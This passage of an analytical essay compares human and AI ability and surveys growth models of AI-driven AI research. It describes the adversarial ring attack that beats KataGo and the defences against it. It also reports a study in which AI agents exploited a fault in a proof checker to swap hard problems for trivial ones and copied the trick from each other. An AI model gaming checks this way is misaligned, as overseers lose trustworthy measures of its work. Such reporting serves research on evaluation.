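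The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the strict scoring rules that computers use, which many Go players considered a technicality. A later adversary won by capturing stones. It let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring that KataGo's stones had formed. A competent human player can see that the ring is in danger, but KataGo rated it as safe until it was too late to save. This adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move.

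Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make it unbeatable.

The adversary beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor player and loses to ordinary amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. No single scale of Go strength can therefore rank all three. This supports Chalmers's concession that the explosion argument depends on which scale of ability it uses.

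Defending against the attack was difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, Tseng's team ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns learning from each other. For the third, they trained a program with a different kind of neural network. Each defence helped against some known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring.

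People did not regain the lead in Go in the ordinary sense, because a professional who plays normally still loses to KataGo, and Pelrine needed another program to find its weakness. But machines had seemed unbeatable for about five years before anyone found that weakness, so a long winning streak does not prove that a lead is secure against an opponent who looks for weak points. An AI that could notice why it was losing and retrain itself would be much harder to exploit than KataGo, which played the same way every time. However, Tseng's results suggest that even retraining may leave such weaknesses for a while.

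### Whether losing made people better

Professional Go players began studying with programs soon after AlphaGo's victories. Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured the effect in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used a strong program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, comparing the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves had barely changed for decades, then rose clearly after 2016. Players also tried new moves more often, and these were better than earlier novelties.

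Part of the improvement probably came from memorising the programs' openings. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues analysed about 750,000 professional moves and found the largest gains early in the game, where players can prepare at home. But they also found that players made fewer and smaller errors, and that young players gained the most.

Both studies compare people with a fixed standard, and people did get a little closer to it. Neither shows that people narrowed the gap with the best program of the day, because programs were improving in the same years. In January 2018, the Chinese program Fine Art beat Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone head start.

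Chess players have also learned from programs. AI Impacts suggests that the human rating record is probably higher than it would have been without them, and notes that Carlsen called AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, his "hero". *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), which analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players, says that AI has arguably enhanced human play instead of supplanting it. Ratings cannot show how large the effect is, because they compare players with each other. If everyone improved equally, nobody's rating would change. The rating gap between people and programs has still grown from tens of points to hundreds, even though people had full access to the programs' moves.

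### Teams of people and machines

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In the first such match, in 1998, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov. In 2005, an open online tournament allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs won it ahead of teams that included grandmasters, mainly because they were better at choosing which program to trust in each position. For some years, their win was the favourite example of people who expected human judgement to remain valuable however strong machines became.

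The human contribution then faded as programs improved. By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others doubted that people still added much, although Kasparov was confident as late as 2017 that a good operator could help. That same year, a program playing alone won a large tournament of this kind, and the best human-machine team came third. One tournament is weak evidence, but an operator can correct very little in the play of a program rated 800 points higher. Chess programs now nearly pass the "human obsolescence" test, since adding a person hardly changes the result.

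Other fields show a similar pattern. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Adding AI improved the results when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better, apparently because people could not tell when to overrule it. Teams did relatively well at creating text or images and relatively badly at making decisions.

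The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them used AI systems far weaker than today's. Newer studies with language models are less uniform:

- Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written medical cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.
- Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models managed it in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them.
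- Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas. Individuals with AI did as well as two-person teams without it. The study did not test AI alone, so it cannot show how much of the result came from the people.

In the first two studies, people lost much of what the model could offer because they ignored correct answers or left out information it needed. Training and better software could recover some of this loss, but they would only bring people up to the AI's level. To exceed it, people would have to supply something the AI lacks. If Vaccaro's pattern holds, they will be able to do this less often as AI improves, because AI will be the stronger partner at more tasks.

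### Broad tests

Tests that cover many subjects come closer to the definition of parity than any game does. Their main drawback is that machines now score near the maximum within a year or two, after which the tests cannot show how large a lead is or whether it lasts.

One of the few direct contests between people and a model on a modern test used FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In spring 2025, about 40 mathematicians in eight teams had four and a half hours to solve 23 of the problems, with internet access. The average team solved 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini did about as well, at 22%, but the eight teams between them solved 35%.

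FrontierMath's hardest problems, called Tier 4, are research-level. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in the interim Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But no plausible correction could account for most of the rise.

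ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar task. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own method for managing what the model keeps in memory during a long game.

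People were still ahead on the standard set-up. The lower figure is the right one for comparing companies' models, since each model gets the same software, but the higher figure seems more relevant to what machines can do, because memory management is part of the machine. The gap between the two scores also shows that managing memory was a large part of the model's remaining difficulty.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 specialist questions, from ancient languages to particle physics, that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. They selected questions that leading models got wrong, which partly explains why early scores were below 10%. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 53% when it could search the web and run code. A perfect score may not be desirable, because the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only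 chemistry and biology questions had official answers that conflicted with published research. Whether a model surpasses people on the exam also depends on which people it is compared with, since a score of 53% probably beats every individual alive, yet each question has at least one specialist who can answer it.

### The length of task that AI can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure on which AI systems take longer to reach a maximum score. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI attempt them. It fits a curve to show how the AI's success rate changes as the tasks get longer. The measure, called the time horizon, is the task length, in human working time, at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

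GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of three and a half minutes, according to METR. GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from three months to a little over four. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its collection has too few tasks that take people that long.

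A 16-hour horizon does not mean that the AI can do everything a person does in two working days. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and the success rate is only one in two. Suppose, as Ord proposed in 2025, that an AI has a constant chance λ of making a fatal error in each hour's worth of work. It then completes a task of length t with probability exp(−λt), and its 50% horizon is

ln 2 / λ.

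Under this model, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of 14 minutes or less.

If λ falls to zero, the formula gives an infinite time horizon. As Ord points out, this would mean perfect reliability on the tested tasks, not unlimited intelligence. A calculator that never makes a mistake, for example, has an infinite horizon on sums. So a real trend in time horizons could head towards infinity at some date without any intelligence explosion.

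Horizons also give some indication of how long parity with people lasts on a given task. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. Any period of rough parity would then fall within those years. Whether the same is true across the economy is disputed, since METR's tasks are mostly programming.

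### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Until recently, sceptics could reply that tests consist of problems whose answers someone already knows. In November 2025, this reply still looked strong in mathematics. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions online, as Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports. Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced a solution to another Erdős problem. The proof was valid, but it settled an easier version of the problem, about as hard as a competition question.

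The results of 2026 went well beyond earlier ones. In May, OpenAI's model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his and Levent Alpöge's progress on the problem only hours earlier. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had used the same approach, and others accused it of using unpublished work, which OpenAI strongly denies. OpenAI reportedly ran 10,000 AI agents on the problem, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, the company released 706 further results at once.

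On 20 November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. The function carries information about how prime numbers are distributed. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a smaller result about the zeta function that Claude found during a failed attempt to prove the hypothesis.

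Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Volunteers had checked four points:

1. The statement is the standard one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had vetted beforehand.
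2. The code compiles without errors, and dozens of people got the same result.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. Several separately written proof checkers accept the whole argument. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

This is stronger evidence of correctness than a new proof normally has, since human referees miss errors in long papers. But International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by December no journal had published a readable account. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge qualifies for its million-dollar prize. Its rules require publication and two years of scrutiny, and its president said they date from "a pre-AI era". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted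 that no person yet fully understands the proof.

The proof came from a team, so it does not show what Claude could have done alone. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the work towards a promising analogy, and he says that Claude then far outpaced him in parts of mathematics he had not mastered. In early computer-assisted chess, people supplied the strategy and relied on the machine to avoid blunders. Alpöge also supplied direction, but much of the deeper mathematics came from Claude.

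People may not have been far behind. Alessandro Maria Masullo had worked on a generalised version of the hypothesis for almost twelve years without AI and planned to spend another year on his manuscript. His supporters released the 940-page draft within hours of Alpöge's announcement. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, readers using AI models reported problems about eight hours later, and a note in the draft shows that Masullo had yet to state and prove its main theorems. If he can complete the argument, AI will have led on this problem only in speed. Failure would somewhat strengthen the case for a deeper gap, although one failed attempt would prove little.

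Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to judge yet whether it contains the kind of new idea that Klainerman expects only from people. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that proving the hypothesis would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If mathematicians come to understand the proof, that would fit Deutsch's view that people can follow any explanation, even one a machine found first.

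Commentators disagree about how much the result implies for other abilities. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI. Understanding AI considers the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. By the argument from checkable data, AI's lead should be largest in mathematics, which has the best automatic checks of any field. The proof confirms that prediction only for mathematics, so claims about other fields need separate evidence.

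### Tasks at which people still lead

People are still clearly better than machines at handling physical objects in unfamiliar places. A child can clear a table in a house they have never visited, while robots that do such chores are slow and often need help. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it is easier to make machines match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match one-year-olds at perception and movement. He suggested that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while the skills measured by intelligence tests had been evolving for very little time. This explains why machines overtook people at different skills in an unexpected order, but it doesn't imply that machines can never overtake people at all of them.

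People also need fewer examples to learn a new skill. The AI researcher Yann LeCun often says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas companies have needed enormous amounts of data to train self-driving cars. But the teenager has already spent some 17 years learning how objects move. LeCun also argues that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. If so, current AI may be held back less by inefficiency than by lacking the right kind of data and a good way to learn from it.

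The third area is long work without supervision. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech reported that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, which tend to involve several kinds of software, large files and a client with particular wishes. That figure is several model generations old, so the failure rate may well be lower now. Long projects are hard even for a strong system. Under the constant-error model, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would finish a 40-hour job without a fatal error only about 18% of the time. Doubling the horizon to 32 hours would raise the chance to 42%, and doubling it again to 64 hours would raise it to 65%.

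LeCun uses these weaknesses to argue that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He proposes systems that learn to predict the physical world from video and other sensory data and use those predictions to plan. His argument concerns one type of algorithm, the fourth of Ord's possible stopping points, not machines in general. LeCun has repeatedly said that he expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually. His examples are therefore evidence that parity across most tasks may be further off than machines' performance in mathematics suggests, but he does not offer them as evidence of a permanent limit.

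A correct judgement about existing machines can be a poor guide to later ones, as happened in chess. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the strongest program of the day 3½–1½. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to another program, Deep Thought.

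## Growth models of AI that speeds up AI research

Until recently, people did nearly all the research that improved AI. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of how the pace of progress might change once AI does that research. Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, after noticing that rich countries employed more and more researchers but their economies didn't grow any faster.

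### Jones's equation and the AI loop

Jones's equation for the growth of technology is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 62%. The exponent β, which is positive, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts its percentage growth rate by about 29% unless more researchers join. With a fixed number of researchers, technology keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

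To apply this to AI, recent models usually let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research an AI does with a given amount of computing power. As Ord explains, the total amount of AI labour is then computing power C multiplied by efficiency:

L = CA.

If a data centre can run 10,000 AI researchers, it can run 20,000 once their efficiency has doubled. Replacing L with CA in Jones's equation gives

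dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, which makes the exponent 1 + λ − β greater than 1. This is because each improvement then adds AI labour faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

If λ is 0.7, the exponent is 1.2 when β is 0.5 and 0.8 when β is 0.9. The table shows how long progress takes with each of these exponents, and with the borderline exponent of 1, if the first doubling of efficiency takes time T.

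| Exponent | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Thousandfold gain (ten doublings) | Millionfold gain (twenty doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8T | 7.2T |
| 1 | 1 | 10T | 20T |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20T | 101T |

At 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that efficiency reaches infinity after about 7.7T. At 0.8, they get longer, but efficiency still eventually passes every level. Diminishing returns slow progress in this model without setting a ceiling. Ord points out that the ceiling is missing only because the equation has such a simple form. To represent one, the modeller has to add another term, such as the damping effect in Ord's own equation. Jones's equation provides no basis for deciding whether to include such a term.

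### Whether software improves faster than research effort grows

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated which side of the borderline AI research is on. They asked whether an AI that can do all the work of AI research could produce an intelligence explosion through software improvements alone. This matters because chip factories take years to build, while a company can install better software on its existing computers straight away.

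Their main quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. In Jones's terms it equals λ/β, so an explosion requires r above 1. In the two cases in the table, r is 1.4 and about 0.8.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. In Eth and Davidson's calculations, which ignore duplicated effort, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days if r is 3, and 41, 55, 74 and 100 days if r is 0.7. Even with an r of 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to the total yearly improvement in leading AI systems when they were writing. Progress could therefore be very fast for a while without an explosion.

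They also expect a jump in speed at the start. In 2025, a developer with enough computers to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards. They suggest this extra labour might cut efficiency's doubling time from about six months to one or two. However, the first AI that can do all the research might be very expensive to run. If it needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

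To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared improvements in software with growth in the number of people working on it. They relied largely on studies by the research organisation Epoch AI, whose central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for learning Atari games from less data, 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles and 1.1 for linear programming, a common method for planning problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers, which gives an r of 4.

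They then raised their estimate because these figures leave out some improvements. Techniques applied after a model's main training might double r, and new abilities might double it again. Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4. These adjustments seem to go in the right direction, but their size is largely guesswork, and the result depends on that size. Without them, the image recognition estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both explosion and slowdown.

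Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. But they argue that much room for improvement remains, since a human brain does perhaps 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers in 2025 were using close to 10²⁶ to train the largest models. If those figures are about right, training could become at least a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, as Carlsmith's range shows, but nothing in the comparison suggests that efficiency gains are about to end.

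### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues for separating how much work AI does from which tasks it can do at all. In the paper's example, a model that treats AI labour as a single total oddly implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world.

In his model, research consists of many tasks, all of which have to get done. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Another number, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If σ is 0, no amount of extra work can make up for it. The tasks are complements as long as σ is below 1.

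An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people doing the remaining tasks hold everything up. However much computing power there is, research output can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is now the number of human researchers. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0, the limit is tenfold, as in Thorstad's bottleneck example. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, it is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the limit comes from the shortage of AI labour, because developers must spread the same computing power over more tasks. Ideas keep getting harder to find while the total amount of labour stays the same.

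Tadepalli derives a ratio for each condition, and an explosion occurs in the model if both ratios are above 1. The efficiency ratio is Eth and Davidson's r, applied to the cost of running AI instead of the cost of training it. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The logarithms of these growth factors are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an efficiency ratio of 1.07.

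Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none of the longer ones. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before, based on how much of the total working time in METR's task collection comes from tasks of each length. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from more computing power, he gets capability returns of 3.45.

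That figure is well above 1, but it depends on little data. Tadepalli fitted the distribution of long tasks to the 15 in the collection that had taken people more than four hours. Including all tasks over one hour would give returns of about 1.4, as would setting σ to 0 instead of 0.61. Making both changes would give about 0.5. Length is also an incomplete measure of difficulty, since a short task such as choosing what to study next may be harder to automate than a long routine one.

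To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. The results were:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

He warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and the data are too poor to support a precise probability. A more reliable result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

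Most of the uncertainty also comes from efficiency. Learning its true rate of growth would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Explosions occurred in 85% of the draws in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

The four estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli combines differ greatly. He gives half the weight to a study which found that the computing power open models need to reach a given score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Used alone, that rate gives efficiency returns of about 1.4. At the other extreme, a study rebuilt older language models with and without particular innovations and found that most of the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with model size. Only a 2.6-fold gain over the period was independent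 of size, which would put the returns at about 0.1. If that study is the better guide to progress on a fixed set of chips, an explosion from software alone looks very unlikely.

### Experiments and the compute bottleneck

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Those researchers also need computing power for experiments, such as training a small model to see whether a new method works. A company with a million AI researchers and no more computers than before might have many more ideas than it could test.

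How serious this is depends on how well researchers can replace experiments, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. Above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and at 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Suppose research labour grows a thousandfold, computing power for experiments stays the same, and the two start with equal weight. With an elasticity of 2.58, research output rises about 330-fold. With 0.5, it can never more than double, and with 0 it does not rise at all.

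Tadepalli reports that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in two ways in 2025. They got 2.58 when they treated all research computing as the input, and −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, when they considered only experiments at the scale of the largest current models. Which estimate is more relevant therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

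Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think AI researchers can make progress with limited computing power. More efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments. Small experiments can also help predict how larger models will behave, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also find mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and spend more time on methods that need little computing. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that this may not be enough if the most useful experiments have to get larger as the models do.

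The study of older language models suggests that this is a real problem. If the largest gains come from methods whose benefit grows with size, small tests will tend to understate those gains, and researchers could discard the best ideas. They could still extrapolate from a series of small tests, as OpenAI did, but that works only if the trend continues at larger sizes.

Counting experiments as a research input also lowers the estimate of efficiency returns. Spending on computing has grown faster than staff numbers, so the same software progress took more total input than staff numbers alone would indicate. In Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's figures, computing has about two thirds of the weight, which raises the logarithmic growth of research input from 0.86 to about 1.15. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth of 0.92 by this gives returns of 0.8, so progress would slow down. Even that estimate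 depends on efficiency gains reducing the computing needed for experiments as quickly as they reduce the computing needed to run AI researchers.

### How long each round of improvement takes

The equations so far assume that AI gets better at research continuously. In practice, a developer has to design a change, train or modify a system, and deploy it before the system can contribute to the next improvement. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

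Suppose each generation takes six months, so there are ten generations in five years. Even if each gain is far larger than the one before, ten finite gains add up to a finite total. The same is true for any fixed generation time, and for one that shrinks but never falls below some positive minimum.

For capability to become infinite by a finite date, AI must go through infinitely many generations by then. Ord's theorem states this as two conditions. If Tₙ is the length of generation n and ΔAₙ is the improvement it brings, growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

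- ΣTₙ, the total time, is finite, and
- ΣΔAₙ, the total improvement, is infinite.

If the first generation of AI takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into two years. Capability then grows without limit within those two years, even if every generation adds the same small amount. If the generations instead take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first hundred take about 5.2 years and the first million about 14.4, but the total time grows without limit. Capability therefore stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are.

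In Tadepalli's equations, an explosion always leads to infinity at a finite date, because improvements feed back immediately. If each generation took some minimum time, the same returns would still make progress accelerate, but capability would never reach infinity at a particular date. None of these researchers expects anything to become infinite, but the difference affects how quickly capability grows before some other limit stops it.

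Rising growth rates do not show that a measure of AI will become infinite at some date. If the measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues, it increases about 310-fold in a year but remains finite at every date. Doubling times are an equally poor guide to whether it will become infinite. A system that improves fourfold in each six-month generation doubles every three months, and one that improves 16-fold doubles every six weeks, although the generation time is the same.

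It is unclear how far generation times can fall. Ord notes that developers can improve the software around a model in seconds, while a better training method takes months and a new chipmaking technology takes decades. The fastest cycles affect only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower parts change too. Genewein and colleagues add that AI can improve without redesigning itself, by producing tools, proofs and other data that later systems reuse, or by dividing work among specialised agents. Some of these gains would be available almost at once and would shorten the average cycle, but creating and testing each tool would still take time.

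For illustration, take the case with an exponent of 1.2, and suppose that the first doubling takes a year, that each generation doubles efficiency and that no generation can take less than three months. The doublings shorten until the eleventh, which takes exactly three months. From then on they cannot get any shorter, and growth becomes exponential at 16-fold a year. Ord considers a course like this quite plausible and describes it in phases:

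1. AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research.
2. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and growth accelerates.
3. Generations reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches a limit, and growth levels off.

The final plateau could be at any of the limits in his list, so the phases do not imply that AI ends up far more capable than people. He also points out that AI research does not need to accelerate indefinitely to change the world quickly. If AI just made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year.

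Ord's analysis also limits what estimates of returns from past data can show. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how capability and progress are related over the whole future, and a few years of measurements cover only a small part of that. He treats returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but not proof of one. Returns below 1 are limited evidence against it, since later improvements could be easier.

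### The difficulty of judging improvements

Genewein and colleagues discuss other things that could slow progress, including electricity and chip costs and deliberate slowdowns by governments. They are less worried about ideas getting harder to find. Even if a field needs 18 times as many researchers to maintain its pace, as chip-making did, a company could start that many AI researchers within hours by moving computers from other work, whereas training people takes years.

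This would help, but a single increase has only a temporary benefit. With the values from the slower case above, 18 times as many researchers make progress about 7.6 times as fast at first. If their number then stays the same, the growth rate returns to its old level once technology has improved by a factor of about 9.5. To sustain the faster pace, the company would have to keep adding AI researchers, which again depends on efficiency or new computers.

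The more serious obstacle may be telling whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Growth models include only improvements, but developers have to find them among many changes that do nothing or cause harm. An automatic loop also repeats any mistake in its tests, so if a test rewards the wrong behaviour, each new generation may score higher while getting worse at the work the test is meant to measure.

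Identifying real improvements could get harder as the easy ones run out. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI systems propose 1,000 changes, 20 of which are real improvements. A test that accepts 90% of the real improvements and 5% of the other changes would accept 18 real improvements and 49 false ones, so 27% of accepted changes would be real. If only 2 of the 1,000 proposals were real improvements, that share would drop to about 3%. Running more AI systems would produce more proposals but wouldn't raise the share, so developers would need a better test.

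Today developers can compare an AI's work with that of experts or ask experts to judge it. Genewein and colleagues point out that this no longer works, or takes too long, once AI is better than the experts at the task. They see two possible substitutes. Developers could automate the creation of tests, for example by having systems compete against each other, though it is unclear how to turn the results into a practical measure of general ability. Developers could also judge AI by open-ended achievements such as scientific discoveries, but these are rare, so each cycle would be slow.

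Powerful systems can also exploit faults in the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a fault in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. According to the study, the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose sanctions or call in the experimenters. Using AI to check AI may therefore help if the checkers do not join in the cheating.

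The evaluation problem seems less severe for efficiency than for general ability. Developers can fairly easily measure whether a new system gets the same results with half the computing power, at least on tasks they already know how to score. It is much harder to measure whether the system has better judgement about which research to pursue. An automatic loop could therefore make AI much more efficient while its judgement improved slowly or not at all.

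### What growth in efficiency means for ability

Because A usually measures efficiency, its growth does not necessarily mean that AI can do more kinds of things than people can. A thousandfold increase in A means that the same computers do a thousand times as much work. Ord therefore describes such models as showing an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He regards them as a rough lower bound on what might happen, since AI researchers could also look for ways to make AI more intelligent.

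He also thinks that even with unlimited computing power, current systems might still do worse than people where nobody can automatically check the answers. Both the equation and the time horizon could then go to infinity while people kept an advantage in some fields.

Tadepalli's separate measure of capability does not remove this difficulty. It is the share of human research tasks that AI can do, so it can never exceed 100%. If an AI became better than every human researcher at choosing what to study, this would appear in the model only as an increase in efficiency. He acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which other forecasters consider important.

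More labour could still give AI a large lead in overall achievement if many human-level systems can outperform human organisations by working together. But human groups benefit from combining people with different skills, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much nearly identical AI systems would gain in the same way. A thousand copies of one system can check a thousand possible proofs, but they may all overlook the same idea.

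A gap in output can also open without an explosion. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about three years at an exponent of 1.2 and about ten years at 0.8. In either case, human researchers without AI would fall far behind, provided AI could already do the same work. But that conclusion is partly built into the models, because they either leave out human researchers or keep their number and ability fixed. The equations cannot show whether people could narrow the gap by using AI or improving their own abilities.

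## What is measured when AI does AI research

The growth models depend on numbers that only AI companies can supply, especially how much their own AI speeds up their research. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these numbers, and Anthropic let outside researchers examine its internal data. Most published figures measure how much work AI does, but only a few measure how much faster AI improves as a result.

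### Why ten times the output is not ten times the progress

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The average contributor produced about eight times as much code as before.

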